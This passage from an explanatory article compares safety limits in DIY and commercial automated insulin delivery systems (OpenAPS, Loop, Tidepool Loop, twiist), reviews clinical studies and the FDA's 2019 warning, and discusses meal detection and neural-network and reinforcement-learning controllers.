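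In Objective 2, users practice overriding the system. They disconnect the pump in the app as they would for a shower, reconnect it, and set a temporary glucose target. During the approval stage, a suggestion expires after about nine minutes, so users cannot approve a dose based on an outdated glucose reading.

Only the exam in Objective 3 tests knowledge directly. A wrong answer locks the question for an hour, and the answers may appear in a different order on the next attempt. These measures discourage guessing but don't prevent it, and users can ask for hints in the project's online groups. The later stages mostly check that the user has performed the required actions and waited long enough. For example, a user can complete Objective 6 after five days even if they had several lows, although the developers advise fixing the settings first.

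The waits still have some value because five days include nights, meals and probably some exercise, which an exam does not. The drawback is that someone who loses their phone without a backup of their settings has to start again from Objective 1, however experienced they are, and has no automatic protection from lows until they reach Objective 6.

### How Loop's limits differ

Loop started with limits much like those of oref0, but its forecast follows the whole predicted course of glucose. The user sets a Glucose Safety Limit, and according to LoopKit's *Algorithm Overview*, Loop doses insulin to reach the target without letting the forecast fall below that limit. For example, with a limit of 70 mg/dL, Loop stops basal insulin if glucose is 150 and the forecast dips to 65 before recovering to 120. The basic oref0 formula estimates only the endpoint, so it could miss the dip.

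In its usual mode, Loop changes only the basal rate, up to a maximum the user enters. If it lacks any data it needs for a forecast, it lets the current temporary rate run out. According to *Basal Adjustments*, part of Loop's older documentation, this takes no more than 30 minutes, after which the scheduled rate returns.

For years, Loop had no direct cap on insulin on board and relied on its forecast to avoid giving too much. Version 3.2.0 added a cap, which LoopKit describes as a new safety feature. Loop now gives no automatic insulin above the scheduled basal rate if it would bring insulin on board to more than twice the user's maximum bolus. Someone with a maximum bolus of 5 units has a cap of 10 units.

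This cap is far looser than oref0's default of zero, and it makes one setting control two different risks. A user who raises the maximum bolus from 5 to 8 units to cover large meals also raises the automatic cap from 10 to 16 units, including at night. The cap does not apply to manual boluses, and *Algorithm FAQs* notes that Loop gives no warning when a manual bolus exceeds it.

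## How did do-it-yourself users change the limits, and what happened?

People who build their own insulin systems choose targets, dose limits and fallbacks that a manufacturer would otherwise set. They have also relaxed one of their own strictest rules, the ban on automatic boluses. In published studies, their glucose control is about as good as that of people using commercial systems. The evidence on rare emergencies is much more limited, because most participants chose these systems themselves and no company is responsible for the whole system.

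### Which restrictions users replaced

Control-IQ uses the same target glucose range for everyone in a given mode, so users can't set a lower one. Loop and OpenAPS let users enter their own target.

DIY users also removed forced exits from automated mode, like those that led people to stop using the MiniMed 670G. The developers of OpenAPS designed it to run without any particular action from the user, and it resumes automatic dosing by itself after missing or contradictory data.

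The third complaint was about settings that users could not change. In *Fully closed-loop systems*, Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) criticize the "one-size-fits-all" design of commercial products, many of which use trade-secret algorithms. Dana Lewis of OpenAPS is a co-author, so the review is hardly neutral, but the criticism has some basis. Unlike OpenAPS, for example, the MiniMed 780G does not let users change the basal rate or correction factor in automatic mode.

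Commercial systems also restrict users to particular pumps and sensors, which a patient's health plan may not cover (Braune, Lal and colleagues, 2021, *Open-source automated insulin delivery*). DIY software connects a much wider range of devices.

Each of these restrictions also protected users. A fixed target stops people from aiming too low, and a forced exit keeps the system from dosing for hours on a bad sensor. A tested combination of pump and sensor is less likely to misread its signals. DIY users took over responsibility for these three protections from the manufacturer.

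### How oref1 brought back the automatic bolus

Because oref0 could change only the basal rate, it responded slowly to meals. Its successor, oref1, gives small boluses, which the developers call supermicroboluses, as often as every five minutes while the user is digesting a meal.

OpenAPS replaced the ban with a series of checks:

1. The software reads how much insulin is left in the pump's reservoir.
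2. It retrieves the pump's full dosing history, calculates how much insulin the person needs, and notes what the reservoir level should be when it gives the dose.
3. It works out how long the pump would have to withhold basal insulin to bring glucose back into range if the body absorbed no more food. It sets the basal rate to zero for that long and verifies that the pump is doing this.
4. Just before dosing, it checks that no other bolus is under way and reads the reservoir again.
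5. It gives at most one-third of the insulin the person needs.

The second reservoir reading reveals a dose that the software has not recorded. If another device has given a bolus in the meantime, the reservoir will hold less than expected.

The one-third limit protects against an overdose when two OpenAPS computers pass every check at the same moment. If the person needs 1.5 units, each computer gives 0.5. The total of 1.0 unit is two-thirds of the need, so the double dose is still safe from overdose, provided the calculation was right.

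The limit slows delivery only slightly, because the software recalculates every five minutes. If nothing else changes, it gives 0.5 units, then 0.33 (a third of the remaining 1.0), then 0.22, so the person receives 1.05 of the 1.5 units within ten minutes. At a ceiling of 3 units an hour, oref0 would deliver 0.5 units in that time, including the normal basal insulin.

### Taking insulin back without the user's help

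The zero basal rate matters most if the connection fails or the person stops absorbing food. Suppose someone's glucose is 160 mg/dL after lunch, with 2 units of insulin on board, a sensitivity factor of 40 mg/dL per unit and a target of 110. The software expects the rest of the meal to add 90 mg/dL:

eventual glucose = 160 − (2 × 40) + 90 = 170

The person therefore needs (170 − 110) ÷ 40 = 1.5 more units, and oref1 may give 0.5. If digestion stopped at that moment, glucose would fall toward 160 − 80 − 20 = 60. Bringing it back to 110 would require withholding 1.25 units of basal insulin, which takes about 94 minutes at a basal rate of 0.8 units an hour.

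The computer therefore sets a 94-minute suspension of basal insulin on the pump before it orders the bolus. If the computer then crashes, glucose should still return to 110 without anyone waking up or eating. oref0 required that the user be able to offset the software's worst mistake with food, whereas oref1 requires that the pump be able to offset each bolus by withholding insulin later, which also works during sleep.

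This design is meant to avoid dangerously low glucose, but it can leave glucose moderately high. If the connection fails but digestion continues, the person misses both the rest of the meal insulin and the 1.25 units of basal. Their glucose would then settle at about 200 mg/dL until they noticed.

The protection is also slow. The bolus starts lowering glucose before the lack of basal insulin can raise it, so glucose may temporarily dip below the target. OpenAPS describes the protection as "good" against lows in general and "very strong" against severe ones.

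None of the checks detects a false glucose reading. The one-third limit guards against duplicate doses, but if a sensor keeps reading too high, five boluses in 20 minutes would deliver 87% of a dose the person doesn't need. The limit on insulin on board still applies and is the more important protection in that case. The checks would not detect a leak either, because the reservoir falls by the expected amount whether or not the insulin reaches the body.

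OpenAPS reports that oref1 is at least as safe as oref0 at avoiding low glucose, but gives no figures. As a precaution, the original design stops the small boluses once the body has absorbed the carbohydrate the user entered, usually after a few hours. The software then returns to oref0's rules for the night.

### What later versions relaxed

Users soon asked for more help with meals, and developers added a feature for unannounced meals. It lets the algorithm respond quickly to an unexpected rise in glucose, even if the user has entered no carbohydrate. This loosens the original requirement that someone report food first. Lal and colleagues warn that such a controller needs safeguards against sensor noise and glucose rises not caused by food.

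Another feature, dynamic sensitivity, keeps adjusting the insulin sensitivity factor according to the person's total daily insulin and recent glucose trend. Lowering glucose from 200 to 110 mg/dL takes 2.25 units of insulin at a factor of 40 and 3 units at a factor of 30, so if the software wrongly moves the factor from 40 to 30, each correction becomes a third larger. A sensor error that creates a false trend could therefore distort both the glucose reading and the factor the software uses to respond to it.

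iAPS, an iPhone app that uses the OpenAPS algorithm, lets users set their own maximums for the basal rate, a single bolus and a single carbohydrate entry. iAPS's *Pump Settings* warns that the app enforces these limits without an alert. If the maximum bolus is 5 units and the user enters 6, the app delivers 5. A user who doesn't notice the missing unit may misjudge why glucose is high later.

The carbohydrate limit does not apply to entries made from a watch or through Nightscout, a remote monitoring service. The documentation also warns that the app's default insulin duration of five hours is probably too short. This can cause stacking, where the software adds insulin while earlier doses are still working.

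Trio, a related iPhone app, now has a version that is simpler to set up, so more people should be able to use it. According to Lal and colleagues, OpenAPS has more adjustable settings than any other automated system, and few specialists know it well enough to tune them. Users with problems ask online volunteers for help because there is no dedicated support line.

### What the studies found

The best evidence comes from CREATE, a randomized trial in New Zealand published in 2022. It compared a modified version of AAPS with a sensor-augmented pump, the same type of comparator used in the main Control-IQ trial. The largest study of new users, by Lum and colleagues, followed Americans who had decided to start Loop. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of young people in British Columbia who used either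 open-source systems or Tandem's t:slim pump.

| | CREATE | Lum and colleagues | Hejla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomized trial, 24 weeks | New users followed for 6 months, no comparison group | Past records, up to 18 months |
| Open-source users | 44 | 558 | 143 |
| Comparison group | 53 | None | 55 |
| Ages | 7–70 | 1–71 | 19 or younger |
| Time in range, open-source users | 61% to 71% | 67% to 73% | 61% to 62% |
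| Time in range, comparison group | 58% to 55% | None | 59% to 62% |
| Severe hypoglycemia, open-source users | None | 51 events in 35 people | 1 person |
| Ketoacidosis, open-source users | None | None confirmed | None |

In CREATE, adjusted time in range was 14 percentage points higher with AAPS than in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), a difference of more than three hours a day. Some of this difference arose because time in range fell in the comparison group. Among people using AAPS it rose by ten points, about the same improvement as in the Control-IQ trial.

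CREATE provides less evidence about emergencies, because its 44 AAPS users contributed about 20 years of use in total. At the rate of severe hypoglycemia that Karges and colleagues found with commercial closed loops, that much use would have about a one in three chance of producing no events. 2 Minute Medicine also notes that participants started with fairly low HbA1c and that few had low incomes.

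The trial tested the algorithm more than do-it-yourself use. Everyone in the AAPS group had the same pump, type of sensor and version of the app. Outside the trial, people combine whatever devices they can get and may change the settings or the code whenever they like.

A smaller randomized crossover trial, described in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023), reached a similar result. Twenty adults used AAPS for four weeks. Their glucose control was comparable to that of people on commercial systems, and the researchers found no safety concerns.

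### Severe lows among Loop users

Lum and colleagues reported 18.7 episodes of severe hypoglycemia per 100 person-years, more than three times the rate in the registry that Karges and colleagues studied. Lum and colleagues suggest the rate was higher because weekly text and email prompts caught events other studies would miss, and because Loop users had a higher risk to begin with. Five of the 51 episodes involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. The reviewers attributed one episode to Loop itself, and it was not among those five.

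Participants had reported a far higher rate, 181 per 100 person-years, for the three months before they joined. The comparison is weak evidence of a tenfold improvement because the earlier figure came from people's memories, while the researchers reviewed each later event and required a description that fit a strict definition.

Most of the episodes in the earlier figure also came from a few people. Of the 545 who answered, 29 had three or more episodes, and they accounted for 162 of the 247 reported. People may well try a new system after an unusually bad few months, and some of them would have improved anyway. Loop may have reduced severe lows, but the study cannot show by how much.

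The glucose results are more dependable because sensors recorded them before and after. Time in range rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points, starting on the first day, and average HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.5%. Time below 54 mg/dL fell very slightly. The starting average HbA1c was already good, so there was less room for improvement than in most trials.

### Comparisons with commercial systems

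In British Columbia, time in range did not differ significantly between open-source and Tandem users at any visit. HbA1c was half a point lower with the open-source systems at 12 months, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant at 18 months. By then the researchers had HbA1c results for only 14 of the 143 open-source users and 23 of the 55 Tandem users.

Hejla and colleagues conclude that open-source systems are a safe, "non-inferior" alternative, but the later results don't support so strong a conclusion. At 18 months, the confidence interval for time in range ran from 5.7 points worse to 6.1 points better, so there could be a meaningful difference in either direction. The study also included only people who had used their system for at least six months, which excluded anyone who stopped after an early scare.

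BC Diabetes, a clinic where some of the researchers work, built and supported these users' systems, so they were not quite do-it-yourselfers either. The study is therefore better evidence for what open-source software can do with professional help than for what happens when a family sets it up alone.

*A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* describes a British study of 30 DIY users and 38 people using an older commercial system, the MiniMed 670G. After six months, time in range was 78.5% with the DIY systems and 68.2% with the 670G. The 670G's frequent exits from automated mode may explain part of the gap, but so may differences between people who build their own systems and people who don't.

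### Who and what the studies miss

Self-selection affects nearly all of this research outside the randomized trials. Among the Loop users who gave their income, 70% lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year. People with the time and confidence to build an insulin system probably also check their glucose more often and respond faster when something goes wrong, so the same software could work less well for an average pump user.

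The Loop study also lost track of some users. Lum and colleagues excluded 241 of the 799 new users who joined, nearly all because they supplied too little data or none. Of the 558 who remained, 77 stopped sending Loop data during the six months. Fifteen of these said they had given up Loop, but it is not known whether the other 62 had too, so the share who quit could be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

Surveys are even more biased toward satisfied users. Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life of patients*, surveyed 62 AAPS users in Brazil, whose HbA1c fell from 7.3% to 6.5%. Someone who had quit AAPS after an insulin overdose would be unlikely to respond to a survey of current users.

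Injury reports to regulators don't fill this gap. A volunteer project, unlike a manufacturer, has no department that collects these reports and passes them to the FDA, and users may hesitate to tell a pump company that unauthorized software was controlling the pump. Lal and colleagues point out that DIY projects track software faults in public and so are more open than most companies. However, these public lists don't show how many people the faults hurt.

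The number of users is uncertain too. Lum and colleagues estimated that Loop had up to 9,000 users in early 2020, based on orders for the radio link the app needed. Braune and colleagues estimated that all open-source systems together had more than 10,000 users worldwide in 2021. Nobody can calculate the rate of serious harm without better counts of users and injuries.

### The 2019 overdose and the FDA's warning

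In May 2019, the FDA warned patients against using unauthorized devices to manage diabetes, including sensors, pumps and automated dosing systems. It had received a report of an insulin overdose that needed medical treatment. The patient survived, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019).

Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) describes a patient who used an authorized glucose sensor with an unauthorized device that converted the sensor's signal into glucose values using its own algorithm. The device sent those values to an unauthorized dosing system. The values were repeatedly too high, so the system gave too much insulin. The FDA could not tell whether the device had sent wrong values or the dosing system had misread its signal.

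By default, OpenAPS limits insulin on board to zero, which guards against this kind of fault, but the FDA did not name the dosing software or give its settings. The patient may have raised such a limit, or the software may not have had one.

The AAPS users in the Brazilian survey also relied on an add-on transmitter, MiaoMiao, to get readings from their sensors. Many DIY users had no other way to connect the sensor they could afford. The FDA acknowledged that cost was one reason people built these systems, but still advised them to use only devices it had reviewed. JDRF was less strict. MedTech Dive quotes its view that each person should weigh the risks and benefits "from their own perspective".

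One report is enough to prove that the danger is real, but not to show how common it is. The FDA's broader argument, which does not depend on the frequency, is that two devices can each work properly and still fail together, and that nobody had thoroughly tested this pair.

### The clinicians' answer

Doctors already had some patients using these systems. An international group of 44 health professionals and four legal experts published a consensus statement online in November 2021 and in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* in January 2022. Nine diabetes organizations endorsed it, according to the Berlin Institute of Health.

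In their statement, Braune and colleagues do not recommend open-source systems over commercial ones for everyone. They want clinicians to weigh the person's best interest against the risks, and to support those who make an informed choice. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reports that they also ask professionals to report adverse events promptly to regulators. This would reduce the number of missing reports, provided patients tell their doctors what they use.

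The group's members had experience with open-source systems and were probably more favorable to them than the average diabetes doctor. When they wrote, they had no safety and efficacy data from randomized trials. They listed the lack of control groups and likely self-selection among the weaknesses of the evidence.

CREATE's results, which came out later that year, supported their view of the algorithm but left the FDA's objection to untested combinations open, because the trial used only one combination. A clinician can therefore reasonably support a patient who uses a well-studied open-source algorithm and still advise against an add-on that changes the sensor's readings. Hejla and colleagues report that the main American and European diabetes associations now advise clinicians to help patients who choose these systems.

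### How Loop became a regulated product

Tidepool, an American nonprofit, set out in 2018 to get FDA clearance for Loop. According to Stanford Health Care, the agency received the application at the end of 2020 and cleared Tidepool Loop on 23 January 2023. Tidepool planned to rely on the Loop study, which several of its staff co-authored.

Much of the evidence therefore came from people who had used the unregulated version at home. Innolitics reports that the main analysis covered 175 of 872 participants. They were at least six years old, used one of two specified insulins, and had stayed within Tidepool's proposed limits at least 90% of the time. Their time in range rose from 62% to 70%. Severe hypoglycemia fell from 192 to 42.3 events per 100 person-years, and reviewers linked one of the 23 events to Loop.

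The rate of 42.3 is more than double the 18.7 that Lum and colleagues reported for their whole group. This does not suggest that the limits caused harm, because the numbers are small and the two analyses may have counted events differently, but it gives no sign that the limits prevented severe lows either. The analysis also selected people who happened to use moderate settings, rather than assigning people to use them.

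The FDA file describes what Tidepool fixed and what it left to the user:

- The glucose range that the app aims for can be anywhere from 87 to 180 mg/dL. The app warns the user about values outside 100 to 115.
- The Glucose Safety Limit, below which a current or predicted reading stops insulin, can be between 67 and 110 mg/dL. The app warns about values outside 74 to 80.
- A health professional has to provide the initial settings, including the maximum basal rate and maximum bolus, as part of the prescription.

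Users can go past the warnings but not the outer limits, which they cannot change by editing the code. For example, a user can set a target of 90 after seeing a warning, but cannot set a target of 80. This still gives users much more freedom than Control-IQ does.

Tidepool Loop adjusts basal insulin automatically but needs the user to confirm each correction bolus, according to ACP's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023). This makes it more cautious about corrections than oref1. The FDA had already authorized Control-IQ's automatic corrections in 2019, so it did not require confirmation for every product.

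The clearance also addressed untested combinations of devices. The FDA reviewed Tidepool's plan for connecting and validating new devices, so that compatible pumps and sensors could be added later if they met criteria set in advance. Finding a pump was harder, because Tidepool depended on manufacturers' commercial decisions, whereas the first DIY builders had used pumps that accepted their commands. DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reports that Medtronic and Tidepool dropped their joint project in 2023, while Insulet put its resources into the Omnipod 5.

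### From Tidepool Loop to twiist

Loop's algorithm now runs on Sequel Med Tech's twiist, which has the same lowest normal target as Tidepool Loop.

In October 2026, the FDA cleared the twiist for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. According to Isaacs, the supporting trial followed 307 adults for 13 weeks. Their HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 7.4%, time in range rose from 57% to 73%, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia. The benefits were similar in people over 65 and in those who needed more than 100 units of insulin a day.

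The twiist trial had no comparison group. In the randomized trial of Control-IQ+ in type 2 diabetes, HbA1c fell by 0.3 points among people who did not get the system, so some of the improvement seen with the twiist would probably have happened without it. No severe lows occurred, which is reassuring, but the trial covered only about 77 years of use.

Isaacs reports that clinicians who know the twiist have found that raising the maximum basal rate lets it correct high glucose quickly, even in people who rarely take boluses. If a person's scheduled rate is 1.5 units an hour and the maximum is 3, the software can add up to 1.5 units an hour. Raising the maximum to 6 lets it add up to 4.5, but it could also add insulin three times as fast when a sensor reads too high.

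## What changes when meals go unannounced or the controller is learned from data?

An insulin system that works without meal announcements has to give a lot of insulin in response to a rising sensor reading. The dose caps that protect people from a false reading therefore also block part of the insulin they need for a real meal. The same conflict arises with a controller learned from data, and engineers find its behavior harder to predict, so it depends even more on limits outside the learned part.

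### A meal or a bad sensor?

Suppose a person eats 60 grams of carbohydrate without announcing the meal. If one unit of insulin covers 10 grams or lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the meal needs six units and would otherwise raise glucose by 240 mg/dL. Half an hour later, the sensor reading has risen from 120 to 160 mg/dL. An ordinary correction to 110 mg/dL would be 1.25 units. To cover the whole meal, the controller would have to give 4.75 units more than that without a meal announcement.

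It also has to act quickly, because insulin absorption is delayed by 30 to 100 minutes, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*.

But a drifting sensor can produce the same rise when the person hasn't eaten. The table shows what a cap on the extra insulin would do in each case.

| Most the system can add | If the person ate: glucose rise left uncovered | If the reading is false: eventual fall in true glucose |
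|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 200 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL |
| 3 units | 120 mg/dL | 120 mg/dL |
| 6 units | None | 240 mg/dL |

For someone whose true glucose is 120 mg/dL, even three units could cause a severe low. No single cap works well in both cases.

A controller can reduce the risk by giving part of the dose, waiting for the next readings and continuing only if glucose keeps rising. Lal and colleagues write that such a controller must also cut insulin rapidly once the rise stops. This protects well against a brief jump in the readings but poorly against a sensor that drifts upward for an hour.

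A fully closed loop also depends more on timely sensor readings. If a user replaces the sensor just before dinner, the system has no readings to respond to while glucose climbs, whereas someone using a hybrid system would still have taken a meal bolus.

### Better evidence that someone is eating

Many research groups have tried to help the controller distinguish glucose rises caused by food from other rises. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of algorithms for unannounced meals. One design compares several measures, including the glucose level, how fast it is rising and whether the rise is speeding up, with thresholds set for each patient. It registers a meal only if most of the measures exceed their thresholds within five minutes.

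The typical algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were correct. For someone who eats three meals a day, that is about one false detection every five days. Detection took 29 minutes on average, and attempts to detect more meals or detect them sooner often produced more false detections.

One team tried to tell meals from sensor faults by having people wear two glucose sensors and comparing the readings. Detection took as long as 58 minutes, by which time much of a meal's glucose may have reached the blood. Another team used motion sensors on the wrist, which recognized eating gestures within seconds. A faulty glucose reading cannot trigger these sensors, but they do not measure how much carbohydrate is in the food, so the controller would still have to estimate the dose.

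Detecting a meal late mostly causes high glucose. Ibrahim and colleagues found that time with low glucose was short in most systems because their designers had made the dosing cautious. They warn that false detections could still cause lows if the system does not account for insulin on board and limit its doses. The evidence is also limited, since only 14 of the 44 studies that connected meal detection to insulin dosing included data from real patients.

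In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to detect meals and recommend a dose. The network detected 83% of meals, after an average of 26 minutes, and one in six of its detections was false. Time in range over the four hours after an unannounced meal was 9.1 percentage points higher than with a hybrid algorithm that had no meal detector. The gain is useful, but the hybrid algorithm was designed to work with meal announcements and did not receive them in this comparison.

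### A standard for fully closed loops

A system that works without announcements meets the minimal definition of a fully closed loop, but it can still control glucose badly. The October 2026 roadmap from Breakthrough T1D, led by Brynn Marks, adds requirements for results. According to Isaacs's summary, the roadmap holds all systems to the same standards, whether they use artificial intelligence, extra hormones or additional sensors.

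| Class | Time between 70 and 140 mg/dL | Equivalent per day | Exercise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 50% | 12 hours | None |
| 2 | More than 70% | 16.8 hours | None |
| 1 | More than 90% | 21.6 hours | None |
| 1a | More than 90% | 21.6 hours | 30 minutes of moderate exercise with no time below 54 mg/dL |

Every class must also keep time below 54 mg/dL under 1%. The range of 70 to 140 mg/dL is narrower than the usual 70 to 180, and the Class 3 minimum corresponds to roughly 70% in the usual range. Marks and colleagues chose the narrower range because emerging evidence links it more closely to small blood vessel damage.

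Fear of low glucose keeps many people with type 1 diabetes from exercising, according to HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026). The exercise test applies only to the top class because the authors consider it somewhat aspirational. It is also fairly gentle, because participants start with glucose between 70 and 140 and have eaten no carbohydrate for two hours, so they have little insulin on board. Cycling home half an hour after lunch is harder to handle, especially if the system has just given a large automatic dose for the meal.

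The roadmap gives patients' experience equal weight with glucose. Trials must show that the system meaningfully improves diabetes distress and quality of life in people who scored poorly at the start, without worsening either in those who were doing well. They must also enroll a representative group, because a company could otherwise get good results by recruiting very engaged people on low-carbohydrate diets, whose meals require little response from the algorithm. HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) reports that users can still choose to bolus for meals, provided the system does not require it.

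These are sensible measures of everyday performance but weak protection against rare overdoses. A person who spent two hours below 54 mg/dL once every ten days would be below that level 0.8% of the time, which is within the limit. Regulators would still need to examine individual episodes and test the system with deliberately false readings.

### Results without meal announcements

Medtronic's next algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, has had its first trial in people. Isaacs reports that 24 adults with type 1 diabetes used it for three consecutive three-week periods. They announced every meal in one period, announced none in another, and chose whether to announce meals in the third.

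| Meal announcements | Average time in range (70–180 mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| Every meal | 82.3% |
| None | 73.8% |
| When the user wanted | 76.7% |

When users stopped announcing meals, time in the target glucose range fell by 8.5 percentage points, or about two hours a day, presumably nearly all of it spent with high glucose instead. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% throughout, and the device caused no serious adverse events.

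Participants had an average HbA1c of 6.9% and had already spent about 83% of their time in range on the 780G, so Vivera only matched the older algorithm when meals were fully announced. Its advance is in how well it controls glucose without announcements. People with higher HbA1c, who more often miss meal boluses, have more to gain from such a system, but this trial cannot show how well it would work for them. The trial also did not measure the burden of each approach.

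Vivera still limits how low users can set their glucose target, but its minimum is 90 mg/dL, compared with 100 for the 780G. The lower setting leaves a smaller margin if the sensor reads too high. Most participants kept their target at 100.

The CLOSE IT trial tested the do-it-yourself system AAPS for longer. Adults announced meals for 12 weeks and were then randomly assigned to continue or stop for another 12. According to preliminary results in the review by Lal and colleagues, time in range at the end was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements (95% confidence interval, 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher). The worst case in that interval is a loss of about an hour and a half in range per day, which some people would accept to avoid counting carbohydrate.

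AAPS also did well in Pancreas4ALL, a trial in 16 adolescents at a camp. They spent three days entering exact carbohydrate amounts, three giving rough descriptions of meals and three announcing nothing. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three conditions. The researchers used a locked version of the app, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when teenagers can change their own settings at home. AAPS's built-in limits on bolus size and insulin on board do not depend on whether the user has announced a meal.

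Users who announce fewer meals can more easily forget the announcements they still have to make. Lal and colleagues note that users still have to announce exercise to AAPS, and that this extra step could discourage some from being active.

Adding other hormones is one way to make larger insulin doses safer, because glucagon raises glucose and the controller can use it to counteract an overdose. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a trial in which nine adults spent 27 hours on an insulin-only system and another 27 on one that also delivered glucagon and pramlintide, a drug that slows digestion. Time below 70 mg/dL was 4.7% with insulin alone and 0.9% with all three, while time in range was similar. However, the three-drug device is more complicated, with more drugs to supply and more ways to fail.

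### Training a network to copy a controller

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples. Engineers can train one to imitate an insulin controller that already works:

1. They run the original controller in a large number of situations and record what it received (such as recent glucose readings and insulin doses) and how much insulin it gave.
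2. The network calculates its own dose for each situation, at first almost at random.
3. Training software measures the average of (network's dose − original dose)² and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.
4. The software repeats this until the two doses match closely, and the engineers then test the network on situations it has not seen.

The trained network's main benefit is speed. It replaces a model predictive controller's search with one fixed calculation, so a sophisticated algorithm can run on a pump's weak processor.

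The University of Virginia, where researchers developed the algorithm behind Control-IQ, ran the first clinical trial of such a network. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes stayed at a hotel and used the network for 20 hours and a conventional version of the controller for another 20. University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports time in range of 86% with the network and 87% with the conventional version. The network needed about one-sixth as much computation. Two 20-hour sessions are enough to show that the network behaves much like the controller it copies, but not to find rare errors.

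The team then built a smaller network for its fully closed-loop system, AIDANET. The network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version, according to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a randomized crossover trial in which six adults used the new version for a week at home and spent another week on their usual treatment. Without meal announcements, participants spent 67.7% of their time in range and 1.6% below 70 mg/dL. With a simplified meal bolus, time in range rose to 70.5%.

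The review also reports that, in recorded data, 99% of the small doses from the small network were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, with no difference when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

An error of 0.0317 units would change glucose by little more than 1 mg/dL in someone with a sensitivity factor of 40. But if the network erred by that much in the same direction every five minutes for four hours, the errors would total 1.5 units, enough to change glucose by about 60 mg/dL. The remaining 1% of doses, about three a day at one dose every five minutes, also matter because the figure does not limit how large their errors could be.

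A copied controller also loses a protection that the original may have had. A model predictive controller chooses only among dosing schedules that satisfy its limits. The network that copies it outputs a dose close to the one the original would have chosen, but nothing in the network's calculation keeps that dose within the limits. Clamping the output would restore the limits that apply to a single dose, and tracking insulin on board separately could restore the others.

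The hotel trial used Tandem pumps, so the pump's own maximum dose was a fixed, if loose, limit that did not depend on the network. AIDANET also has a separate component that detects eating and gives a quick first dose, which BiotechHunter's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET* calls a bolus priming system. In the version Ibrahim and colleagues describe, the software estimates the probability of a meal from the shape of recent glucose readings. If the probability is high, it gives a dose based on that probability and the person's total daily insulin, so a small child would get a much smaller dose than an adult for the same rise.

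### Where the network trials stand

Larger trials are under way. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, a conference abstract, compares AIDANET without meal announcements with participants' usual hybrid systems in 34 adults and adolescents at three sites. According to the title, glucose control was better with AIDANET. But participants used it for only five days, and the results for usual care reflect any meal boluses they forgot.

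ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fully Closed Loop At Home (FCL@Home)* lists a home trial that divides its planned 36 participants by HbA1c. Half will have an HbA1c between 8% and 12%, a group missing from the Vivera trial. TrialX's *AIDANET Pediatrics* lists a feasibility study in up to 24 children aged 6 to 13. The study adds correction boluses on request and a tighter glucose goal.

The longest of these trials plans to enroll 40 adults. According to FindATrial's *AIDANET automated insulin delivery in fully closed-loop, hybrid, and mixed modes*, participants will use AIDANET for four weeks without meal information and four weeks with it, in random order. They will also spend four weeks switching between the two modes as they like, and four weeks on their usual system. The free-choice period should show how often people still announce meals when they don't have to.

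Isaacs says neural-network systems are now in phase 3 trials, the stage at which a drug company normally seeks evidence for approval. The registry entry for the 40-person trial lists its phase as "not applicable", which is usual for devices. A trial of that size can measure time in range reasonably well but not severe hypoglycemia. Isaacs adds that it is still unclear how fast these systems adapt when a person's activity changes from day to day.

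Companies are also working on fully closed loops. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Full Report*, which covers a diabetes technology conference, mentions Insulet and Medtronic's Vivera program alongside AIDANET.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the software learns from the results of its own doses instead of copying an existing controller. After each dose, it receives a score called a reward, and it gradually changes its behavior to increase the total. A designer might award one point for each glucose reading in range and subtract 20 for each reading below 70 mg/dL. The software could find a better strategy than any existing controller uses, but it could also find one that scores well and is dangerous in a situation the designer did not foresee.

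Because insulin acts for hours, the software has to connect a low with a dose it gave long before. Designers control this with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

total = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

With readings every five minutes, a low three hours after a dose is 36 steps away. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the penalty for that low counts at 70% of its full value. If γ is 0.9, it counts at about 2%, so the software would learn to give large doses that bring glucose down quickly but cause lows later. One of the controllers in Ibrahim and colleagues' review uses discount factors matched to how insulin acts in each person.

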